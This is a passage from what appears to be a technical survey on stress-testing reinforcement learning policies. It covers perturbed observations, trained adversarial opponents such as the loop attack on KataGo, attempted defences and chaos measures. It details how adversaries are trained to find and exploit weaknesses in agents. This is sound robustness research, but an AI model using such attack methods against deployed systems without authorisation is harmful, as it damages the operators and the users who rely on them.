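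Robust SARSA accounts for future rewards but assumes that the policy's later observations will be correct. Suppose that the two-attractor policy earns a reward of 1 for finishing on the positive side and nothing otherwise. One push from 0.05 brings the state to 0.0375, from which the policy would recover if its next observations were correct. Q therefore doesn't change, so the attack has no basis for choosing that push. It succeeds only where a single push crosses zero, which raises the failure probability to 26%. If the policy instead loses reward at each step in proportion to its distance from the goal, every push lowers Q, and the attack raises the failure probability to the full 30%.

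Trained adversaries can plan a series of errors. In the 2021 paper's method, now known as SA-RL, a second network reads the true state and outputs an error, which the program clips to the limit. This adversary learns by trial and error and needs no access to the policy's internals. On Ant, a four-legged robot, Robust SARSA reduced an ordinary policy's score from 5,687 to 268, and SA-RL reduced it to −872.

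SA-RL has to learn one output for every component of the observation, which is impractical for images. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, which splits the task in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the policy's action should change. An "actor", which is a search procedure rather than a trained network, then looks for the error that changes the action most in that direction. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director has far less to learn than an adversary that has to alter the whole image.

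The division helps even in the two-attractor example. To lower the action, the adversary has to lower the reading when the state is below about 0.57 and raise it when the state is above that. An SA-RL adversary has to discover this switch. A PA-AD director only has to learn to always lower the action, and the actor uses the policy's formula to calculate how to change the reading. The tester therefore needs access to the policy.

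Sun and colleagues proved that the best director, paired with an actor that always finds the right error, produces the strongest possible adversary. In practice, both the director and the actor are approximate.

### How a weak attack makes a policy look robust

A small loss under attack may mean that the policy is robust or that the attack is weak. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary policy for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. It scored 4,620 with no attack, 4,589 under an attack with a borrowed value function, 4,480 with random errors and 4,469 under MAD. A tester who used only these attacks would have reported a loss of 3%, but Robust SARSA reduced the score to 914.

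Training a policy against a weak attack can make it more vulnerable to a stronger one. The 2021 study included a policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, that had trained against the borrowed-value attack. That attack reduced the policy's score only from 2,755 to 2,681, but SA-RL reduced it to 291. An ordinary policy with no such training scored 636 under SA-RL. The first policy had learned to resist the errors that the borrowed-value attack finds, but not the worse errors that SA-RL found within the limit.

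Bugs can have the same effect as a weak method. A search for the largest change in action has to start from a small random change to the true state, because at the true state itself the difference in action and its slope are both zero. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports an error in how a widely copied program for robust training implemented this search. Early in training, the search took such small steps that it hardly moved, and later programs built on the same code inherited the error.

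### Why one set of attackers is not enough

Trained adversaries have settings of their own, such as learning rates, and a poor choice produces a weak attacker. Andam and colleagues examined this in two studies from September 2026. In the first, they trained policies with six methods designed to resist observation errors and attacked each policy with PA-AD under 432 combinations of settings. They then compared the strongest 5% of combinations against each policy, about 22, and found little overlap between policies, so settings that produce a dangerous attacker for one policy often produce a harmless one for another.

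Some of that disagreement may be due to chance, since retraining an attacker with a new random seed can also change its rank. Comparing the strongest settings across seeds for the same policy would show how much of it is due to chance. Either way, a tester can't assume that an attacker tuned on one policy will be equally strong against the next.

For their main results, they attacked each policy with 2,328 trained attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. These came from 776 combinations of settings, each with three random seeds, and included 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers. The table shows scores on Walker2d with no attack and under the strongest attacker of each kind:

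| Training method | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |

WocaR-RL had the highest score without an attack but the lowest under attack. PA-ATLA, which trains the policy and a PA-AD adversary in alternation, held up fairly well against both PA-AD and SA-RL. Andam and colleagues also ran Robust SARSA, which cut PA-ATLA's score by 72%. Without that test, PA-ATLA would have looked like a success. Their proposed method, Advis, had the highest worst-case score on all three robots they tested.

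Robust SARSA looks less far ahead than the other two attacks, but it was the most damaging in 10 of the 18 combinations of training method and robot. SA-RL was the most damaging in seven and PA-AD in only one, although PA-AD had three times as many attackers as Robust SARSA. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, reported that PA-AD beat earlier attacks in every environment they tried. The likely explanation is that an attack with a better theoretical guarantee can be harder to train well. These robots also have short observations, so PA-AD's main advantage over SA-RL helps little here.

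Testing with Robust SARSA alone would still have missed much of the damage an attack could do. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL scored 401 under Robust SARSA but −89 under SA-RL.

### What the attacks cost

The second study, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, gives the computing time for testing one training method on one robot:

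| Attack | Attackers | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 935 |
| SA-RL | 600 | 275 |
| Robust SARSA | 432 | 172 |
| Total | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Testing eight training methods on three robots took about 33,000 CPU-hours, not counting the tests that Andam and colleagues used to choose which policies to report. A machine with 64 processor cores would need about 22 days for this if every core stayed busy. Training each policy took only two to three hours. The policies were tiny, with two layers of 64 units, so the same procedure would take far more computation for a policy that processes camera images.

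A tester can avoid much of this work by first running the attacks that need little computation. One successful attack is enough to reject a policy, so only policies that withstand these attacks need the full set. Andam and colleagues did this, discarding weak candidates after 20 attackers in one study and 40 in the other. They also tried replacing the full grid of Robust SARSA settings with random choices from the same ranges. As the number of random choices rose from 7 to 56, the strongest resulting attack came closer to the grid's strongest but never beat it.

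The second study also shows that training can improve a policy's score under attack. SA-Reg penalises a policy during training if small observation errors can change its action a lot. Adding this penalty to WocaR-RL raised the worst score on Walker2d from 185 to 4,444, but lowered the score without an attack from 6,403 to 4,800.

### Reporting results from many attackers

The average over all attackers is a poor measure because most of them may be badly tuned. In the first study, Andam and colleagues compared five policies under 432 PA-AD attackers. The policy with the best mean and median was one whose performance some attackers reduced to almost nothing, and it ranked above a policy that no attacker could badly damage.

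They recommend reporting the lowest score together with CVaR, here the average score over the strongest few per cent of attackers. With 2,328 attackers, the strongest 1% is 23. The choice of percentage can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-Reg when the average covered the strongest 2% or less, and SA-Reg was ahead for larger shares up to 10%. Only a few attackers exploited SA-Reg's worst weakness, so including more attackers reduced its effect on the average.

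CVaR over attackers also depends on how many weak ones the tester includes. Suppose 20 of 400 attackers reduce a policy's score to zero and the rest leave it at 5,000. The worst 5% of scores then average zero. If the tester adds 400 useless attackers, the worst 5% becomes 40 scores that average 2,500, although the policy is as vulnerable as before. Adding attackers can never raise the lowest score. The lowest score is more relevant for a policy that may face a deliberate attack, and CVaR is mainly useful for comparing policies against the same set of attackers.

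The score for each attacker can also hide failures. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attacker and reported the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the episodes and discards the best and worst quarters. A policy that fell over in one episode in five would show no loss. To measure failures, a tester should apply the failure criterion to every attacked rollout and report the share that fail under the strongest attacker.

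They also used the full set of attackers to choose which version of each policy to report, so the published scores are somewhat optimistic. Picking the best of several training seeds inflates scores in the same way.

### Choosing the size of the errors

The usual values of ε in these robot benchmarks are 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah. Researchers keep to these values so that results are comparable, but the values aren't based on any sensor's specifications. They apply to normalised observations, in which each reading is rescaled by its standard deviation, so an ε of 0.05 allows an error of up to 5% of a standard deviation in every reading, whether it is an angle or a speed.

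For a real machine, the limit for each reading should be based on its sensor's accuracy. If a joint angle typically varies by 0.4 radians and its sensor is accurate to 0.01 radians, the limit is 0.01/0.4, or 0.025 on the normalised scale. Other sensors may need larger or smaller limits, so a single ε would be too small for some and too large for others.

Testing at several error sizes is much more informative than testing at one. Under Robust SARSA on Hopper, Advis led SA-Reg by 640 points at an ε of 0.05, but by only 37 at 0.1. In the two-attractor example, the worst-case failure probability rises steadily from 25% with no error to 40% with errors of up to 0.3. With errors of up to 0.6, the policy fails from every starting state, because the adversary can push the state down wherever it is.

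When every test fails, the tester has to check whether any policy could have passed. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that overly aggressive attacks can make a task effectively unsolvable. Here, the alternative rule a = 1 − s still passes from every start with errors of up to 0.6, because the state never settles below 0.4. The failures therefore come from the tested policy rather than from an unsolvable task.

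The standard definition also lets errors jump from +ε to −ε between steps, which many real sensors can't do. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a later attack that links the errors at successive steps and further weakens policies trained to be robust. *ARB4WM* (2026) lists other attacks in which the adversary alters only selected frames and still does lasting damage. A tester should choose the error pattern that matches the expected fault, such as a constant offset for poor calibration or a few bad frames for a loose connection.

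Some realistic changes to an observation are too large to fit within a small ε. Moving the camera can greatly alter thousands of pixels while leaving the scene recognisable to a person. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* explicitly excludes such changes from its definition of an attack. A policy that withstands every attacker at an ε of 1/255 may still fail when someone bumps the camera, so it also needs testing across a range of camera positions and lighting conditions.

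## Testing against an opponent trained to win

In a game or other multi-agent task, an adversary can control another player and use legal moves to create situations that the tested policy handles badly, without falsifying any sensor readings. These situations can all arise in normal play, so a developer can't dismiss the failure as the result of impossible inputs.

Suppose an opponent in the two-attractor example can push the state by up to 0.05 in either direction at each step, and the policy always observes the true state. The policy's own push, 0.25(s − s³), is weak just above zero and doesn't exceed 0.05 until s passes 0.21. An opponent that always pushes down therefore wins from every start below 0.21, which raises the failure probability from 25% to about 35%. Random pushes of the same size leave it at 25%.

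### How to train the opponent

Write b for the opponent's move. The next state now depends on both players:

s' = g(s, π(s), b)

As with an adversary that alters observations, the tester freezes the policy π and trains the opponent with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, but here the opponent is rewarded for winning.

The opponent needs little access to the tested policy. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) let their opponent play against the policy without limit but gave it no information about the network's weights. An opponent that plans ahead needs somewhat more access, because it has to query the tested network for its actions in positions that haven't come up yet. Anyone who can run a copy of the program can provide this.

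The main difficulty is that an untrained opponent may never win, which leaves it nothing to learn from. In the two-attractor example, random pushes win about 3 times in 1,000 from a start of 0.1 and almost never from 0.2. A tester can start episodes just above zero and raise the starting point as the opponent improves. In a board game, the tester can first train the opponent against a weaker version of the tested policy.

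### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues tested policies for four contests between simulated robots. The policies had trained for at least 680 million time steps through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself and its opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many.

In one contest, a two-legged runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversary won 86%, although it never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

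To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a fixed, typical starting value. Masking hurt the runner against a normal blocker, where it lost 78% of games, but the masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

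In this contest, blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to win. In a penalty shootout, however, such opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so some of the adversary's success there may not have come from its training.

The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where an adversary that falls over loses. One adversary knelt in the centre of the ring and won 88% of games because its opponent fell over trying to tackle it. But the same approach did worse than normal opponents against two other policies. Adversaries also did poorly when the wrestlers were four-legged, which Gleave and colleagues attribute to the adversary controlling fewer of the values its opponent observes (15 instead of 24). A four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement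 Learning* (2022) describes failures in robots that observe few values. A simulated person could make one of these robots freeze by loitering near a corner.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first had, but it had to use a different method, tripping the runner.

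### Beating a superhuman Go program

These robots weren't especially capable, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that idea on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest and evaluate moves, then searches through possible continuations. The amount of search before each move is measured in "visits".

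The adversary also searched, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It began with random weights and played first against an early version of KataGo, then later versions, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against it when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

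They trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing repair:

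| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million it needs over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search clearly helps KataGo, but the adversary's win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so its interval runs from about 58% to 84%.

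Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have used the same strategy against several other Go programs.

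### Three defences and how they failed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these loops. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of that defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this program from scratch through self-play. New adversaries beat all three:

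| Defence | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training computation as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| Loop positions in training, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage includes the compute used to train the original adversary, which served as a starting point. The extra training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer.

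The May 2024 version had trained on positions from the adversaries that beat the December version. This reduced one adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. But after 293 more GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the compute used to train the program, an older adversary won 75% of games at the same number of visits.

In the nine-round defence, the program quickly learned to beat each adversary, but finding the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as learning to beat them. Most of the adversaries used variations on the same loop. The program seems to have learned each variation separately, whereas a person who understands the trick can avoid them all.

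The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the loop weakness, though a deeper transformer might do better. KataGo's *Extra Networks* still described Go networks in 2025 as relatively weak with very large groups and capturing races. KataGo has since adopted transformers, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they misread complicated fights less often. That improvement is in ordinary play, and checking for the loop weakness would require training a new adversary against the new network.

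Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never explore such positions. A common remedy is to train against a pool of past opponents as well. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the drones play half their training episodes against the latest opponent and half against opponents selected from the pool. This is probably better than using the latest opponent alone, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, since the robots that Gleave and colleagues beat had also trained against randomly chosen old opponents.

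### Partners and bystanders

The method has to change when the agents are supposed to cooperate, because an adversary can make the shared task fail by not doing its part, which reveals nothing about the tested policy. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), every tested policy scored zero against an ordinary adversary because the adversary collected no coins. The paper proposes requiring the adversary to behave in a way that would make sense with some possible partner. Adversaries trained this way exposed real weaknesses and distinguished robust policies from fragile ones.

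The adversary can also be a neutral third party, rather than a direct opponent or partner. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains such agents to make the policy fail. For a self-driving car, the neutral agent might be a vehicle in another lane.

### What a winning opponent shows

A tester has to rule out that the adversary wins just by being better at the game, since losing to a stronger player isn't a fault. Wang and colleagues did this by showing that their adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The amateurs' wins also show that the games were winnable and therefore valid tests. Limiting the adversary's computation helps too, since enough training could produce a program that beats KataGo by being better at Go.

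A successful adversary proves that a failure region exists and sets an upper bound on the policy's worst-case performance. Since one opponent beats KataGo at 4,096 visits in 97.3% of games, KataGo's win rate at that setting against its most difficult possible opponent is at most about 3%.

The 97.3% figure does not measure how often KataGo fails against ordinary opponents, because every game in the sample was against the adversary. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited the weakness, so ordinary play must have triggered it very rarely.

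Even a good estimate of the failure rate in ordinary play could quickly go out of date. Once the attack was public, people learned it and used it, so the program became more likely to fail even though it hadn't changed. Past games are a poor guide to a policy's future failures if it may face opponents who try to exploit it.

### When no adversary succeeds

An unsuccessful attack shows only that one training method failed within one compute budget. The original loop adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with search. A tester who had stopped earlier would have reported that search protected KataGo.

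An adversary's success also depends on where its training starts. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the program from the nine-round defence, without using the adversaries from those rounds. After 1,401 GPU-days, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and its progress had stalled. The 4% result understated the program's weakness, because the final adversary from the nine rounds won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. In another experiment, an adversary that started with KataGo's own weights made no progress.

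A report of a failed attack should give the training method, the starting weights, the number of attempts and the amount of computation used. It should also say whether the same procedure beats a policy with a known weakness. If it doesn't, its failure against the tested policy is little evidence of robustness. Better attack methods can also change the result. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that adversaries that also learn to imitate the tested policy have significantly higher win rates than earlier attacks.

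Testers with little computation can start with a search that does not require training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search to find game situations that a team of agents handles badly. This search is much faster than training an adversary, but it does not look for a strategy that an opponent could use to bring those situations about.

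### Whether two attacks use the same weakness

The simplest way to check whether one repair could stop two successful attacks is to play each adversary against a version of the policy that resists the other. KataGo's passing rule stopped the first adversary and barely affected the second, so the two attacks exploited different weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues found another weakness in the December 2023 program, which would give away two stones to recapture one even when a rule against repeating positions forbade the recapture. The adversary that exploited this won 91% of games against that program at 512 visits, but none against the original KataGo, even at four visits.

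This check can make one weakness look like several. After training that cut one adversary's win rate against KataGo to 3%, another adversary won 75% of its games, even though both attacks relied on KataGo misjudging a loop.

A more informative test is to change only the suspected cause, as Gleave and colleagues did with the mask, and see whether the failure disappears. Tseng and colleagues built a small-board position in which Black was winning but the transformer program gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, that estimate fell to 1.7%. If the same kind of change corrects the policy's evaluation of positions from two different attacks, the attacks probably exploit the same weakness.

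Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside KataGo's network by comparing its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a loop and one without. The clearest differences were in a few channels of layer 26. Training against the loop attack had changed the activity of those channels in a similar way, which suggests that they contribute to the weakness. A tester could compare the effects of two attacks on the same channels, though a match would be weaker evidence of a shared cause than a change to the position that stops both attacks.

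## Measuring how fast nearby trajectories separate

A tester can look directly for sensitivity to small changes by starting two rollouts from almost the same state and measuring how quickly they move apart. This takes less compute than training an adversary to find a small change that turns a pass into a failure. The methods come from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how states change over time. They need no reward or failure criterion, which makes them easy to apply but limits what they show.

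The basic measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. If two states start a distance d₀ apart and are dₜ apart after t steps, the exponent is

λ = (1/t) ln(dₜ/d₀)

in the limit of very small d₀ and very large t. With an exponent of 0.1, the gap grows by about 10.5% a step. With a negative exponent, it shrinks.

In the two-attractor example, the next state is f(s) = 1.25s − 0.25s³, and one step multiplies a small gap by the slope f′(s) = 1.25 − 0.75s². At s = 0, which separates the starting states that pass from those that fail, the slope is 1.25 and the exponent is ln 1.25 = 0.223. At the goal, the slope is 0.5 and the exponent is ln 0.5 = −0.693. The failing attractor has the same s² as the goal, so its exponent is also −0.693.

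Every start except zero ends at one of the attractors and has a long-run exponent of −0.693. A tester who averaged the exponent over random starts would correctly conclude that the policy is very stable, even though it fails from a quarter of its starts.

### How to estimate the exponents

A state made up of n numbers has n exponents, because a gap may grow in one direction and shrink in another. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the standard procedure to measure them for trained policies:

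1. Choose a starting state and make n copies of it, each shifted by 0.0001 along a different dimension.
2. Run the original and the copies for ten steps, with the policy choosing actions separately in each.
3. Make the n gaps perpendicular to one another by removing from each gap any part that points along an earlier one. Record how much each gap has grown, then shrink it back to 0.0001.
4. Repeat until the run reaches 1,000 steps. The average logarithm of the growth per step gives the exponents.

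Without the third step, every copy would drift towards the direction of fastest growth, and the tester would measure the same exponent n times. The gaps would also soon become as wide as the system allows and stop growing.

Young and Pugeault averaged the results over 20 starts. Their two-legged walking robot has 18 state variables, so each start needs 19 parallel runs. All 20 starts together take 380,000 simulation steps. By comparison, Gleave and colleagues used 20 million steps to train each adversary against simulated robots. If the simulator draws random numbers, the parallel runs must share a random key, or the noise will make them separate whatever the policy does.

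Subtracting one run from another is less accurate than using equations that track an infinitely small gap directly. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (2008) explains that researchers mostly abandoned subtraction for these equations. The equations require derivatives of the simulator and the policy, which a tester may not have.

Small exponents are hard to measure by either method because the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Suppose two walking robots move at slightly different speeds, so the gap between them grows linearly. The true exponent is zero, but if the gap is 1,000 times its original size after 1,000 steps, the formula gives ln(1,000)/1,000, or 0.007. An estimate of 0.007 from a run of this length may therefore not indicate exponential separation.

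### Stable, chaotic and unstable systems

Young and Pugeault classify systems by the largest exponent and the sum of all the exponents. The sum is the rate at which the volume of a small cloud of starting states grows or shrinks.

| Largest exponent | Sum | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable: nearby runs converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic: nearby runs separate but stay in a bounded region |
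| Positive | Positive | Unstable: nearby runs separate without limit |

The two-attractor example becomes chaotic if its step factor rises from 0.25 to 2, which changes the rule to s′ = 3s − 2s³. Writing s as √2 sin θ turns this into a rule that triples θ at every step, because sin 3θ = 3 sin θ − 4 sin³ θ. Small gaps therefore triple on average, and the exponent is ln 3, or 1.099. From almost any start between −1.41 and 1.41, the state wanders around that range and never settles. An error of one part in ten billion grows to the size of the range in about 21 steps, so even a very careful measurement of the start won't reveal whether the state will be negative after 100 steps.

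This case also shows that the classification is only a rough guide. The system has a single exponent, so the sum of exponents is also positive, and the table would classify the system as unstable even though its state never leaves the range.

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and call a policy chaotic when it isn't. With the step factor back at 0.25 and a second state variable that halves at every step, the exponents at the balance point are 0.223 and −0.693. Their sum is negative, so the point would count as chaotic under the table, but any run that starts nearby moves to one of the attractors and stays there. Before calling a policy chaotic, a tester should check that its runs stay within bounds and keep separating.

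### Chaos in policies that score well

Young and Pugeault tested the reinforcement learning algorithms SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated tasks, training each algorithm three times per task. SAC and TD3 learn directly from experience, while Dreamer V3 trains its policy on rollouts generated by a learned model of the environment. On the three simplest tasks, which involve a point mass or a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 produced stable systems and Dreamer V3 produced mildly chaotic ones. On the four tasks with a walking or running robot, all three algorithms produced chaotic systems. With a controller that did nothing, the largest exponent was zero on every task, so the chaos came from the policies' actions.

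A policy can score highly even when nearby trajectories separate quickly. Dreamer scored 973 out of a possible 1,000 for keeping the walker standing, with an exponent of 0.169. At that rate, a gap between trajectories doubles about every four steps and grows from 0.0001 to 1 in about 55 steps. In another test, a SAC policy controlled the walker from starting positions that differed only in torso angle, by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs diverged after about 50 steps and earned noticeably different total rewards.

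Chaos doesn't always hurt performance. On the cart-pole balancing task, Dreamer scored 979 despite a positive exponent, because the cart and pole kept moving within a small region where the reward was high. Two runs in that region would soon have different pole angles, but the pole would stay up in both.

Young and Pugeault then tried to train the chaos away. Dreamer's model involves chance, so several predictions from one state give different futures. They generated three at a time and penalised the policy for the spread between them. The results were mixed:

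| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, standard | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
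| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent fell on six tasks but stayed positive on five of them. It rose by more than half on the cart-pole swing-up. Reward on the cheetah task fell by 8%.

They also added random noise to the observations on every task except the point mass. The penalty improved performance on four of these six tasks and made little difference on the other two, standing and the cheetah. Yet the exponent had fallen by 61% on standing, the most of any walker task, and had risen on the swing-up, which was one of the four that improved. With only three training runs per task, some of this may be chance, but it suggests that the exponent poorly predicts how well a policy copes with noise. The penalty may also have helped for a different reason, since the spread between predictions reflects the model's uncertainty as well as the separation of real trajectories.

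A low exponent doesn't mean that a policy works, either. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) reports that on a task where a simulated humanoid has to walk, SAC scored 920 with an exponent of 0.192, while PPO scored 28 with an exponent of 0.012. A humanoid that falls and stays down is probably easier to predict than one that walks.

GIFT is a second attempt to reduce chaos. It runs a trained policy from 128 starts, picks the run with the highest reward, and trains the policy further to follow that run. The SAC humanoid then scored 940 with an exponent of 0.0034, so a walking policy doesn't have to be chaotic. GIFT cut SAC's exponents by a factor of at least seven on all six tasks. With PPO, five exponents fell by factors of only 1.3 to 3.2, and one rose.

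For walking robots, the best possible value of the largest exponent is about zero. The state includes the robot's position along the ground, and a policy that doesn't observe this position will never correct a small shift in it. The shift neither grows nor shrinks, so the largest exponent can't be negative.

### Mapping separation across starting states

In the two-attractor example, a long-run average does not show the boundary at zero because almost every run soon leaves it. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) shows the boundary because it measures how much nearby trajectories separate over a fixed number of steps, separately for each starting state.

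Let Φ(s₀) be the state that the closed loop reaches T steps after s₀. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of Φ, and it turns a small initial gap δ into Jδ. The squared length of the new gap is δᵀJᵀJδ. For an initial gap of length 1, its largest possible value is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, written λmax. The finite-time exponent is therefore

σ(s₀) = (1/T) ln √λmax(JᵀJ)

When the state is a single number, J is the product of the slopes along the run, so σ is the average of ln|f′(s)| over the T states from which the steps begin. For the two-attractor example, this gives:

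| Start | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| ±0.01 | 0.222 | 0.187 | −0.498 |
| ±0.1 | 0.143 | −0.192 | −0.593 |
| ±0.5 | −0.363 | −0.527 | −0.660 |
| ±1 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The exponent peaks at the boundary. In two dimensions, these peaks form a line called a ridge. The peak is broad over ten steps, but over 100 steps only starting points within about 0.00000005 of zero have a positive exponent. But too short a run ends before some trajectories have had time to separate.

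Few simulators provide J, so testers usually estimate it on a grid. They run the policy for T steps from every grid point and record each end state. To estimate the columns of J at a point, they subtract that point's end state from each neighbour's and divide by the grid spacing.

This still detects the boundary, even though the peak is narrow. With grid points at −0.01 and 0.01 and runs of 100 steps, the two runs end 2 apart, 100 times their initial distance, so the estimated exponent is ln(100)/100, or 0.046. But the estimate depends on the grid. Halving the spacing raises it to 0.053, still far below the true peak of 0.223.

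Simulating 100 steps from each point on a 200-by-200 grid of starting states takes four million steps. At the same resolution, a grid over four state variables would take 160 billion. Testers therefore tend to map two-dimensional slices. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) maps a lunar lander by varying its position and setting the other six state variables to zero. The lander is motionless in every starting state on that map, so the map excludes starts with a push down and to the right, where several earlier studies found failures concentrated.

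### What a ridge shows

*Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Krishna, Brunton and Song, 2023) applied these maps to vehicles that steer through moving water. It simulated two large eddies side by side, with a goal in the left one. The current reached a speed of 0.314, but the vehicle could add at most 0.1 in each direction, so it had to use the current to reach the goal. One controller planned a short way ahead and kept updating its plan, and the other was a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

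With the planning controller, two groups of vehicles that started close together on opposite sides of a ridge took different routes and ended up at very different distances from the goal. Two groups that started far apart but inside the same ridge-bounded area came together. With the learned policy, a group that started on a ridge soon stretched out along the water, while a group beside it stayed together longer.

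The link between ridges and performance follows from the chain rule. If the cost C is the squared distance from the goal at the end of the run, its gradient with respect to the start is

∇C = 2[Φ(s₀) − goal]ᵀJ

A large J usually makes the cost change sharply between nearby starting states, unless the run ends very near the goal. In the simulations, the ridges lined up with the jumps in cost.

Some ridges also followed lines where the controller switched abruptly from one steering direction to another. Others came mostly from the water's motion. As Krishna and colleagues raised the penalty on control, the vehicles steered less and the ridges approached those of unpowered drifters. Mapping the system without the policy as well would therefore show which ridges the policy created or moved.

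A policy may also do badly because it never crosses a ridge. *Learning to traverse convective flows at moderate to high Rayleigh numbers* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained vehicles to cross a fluid stirred by heat. A policy trained with only a penalty for energy use applied so little thrust that it tended to stay in one circulating cell, behind the ridges around it.

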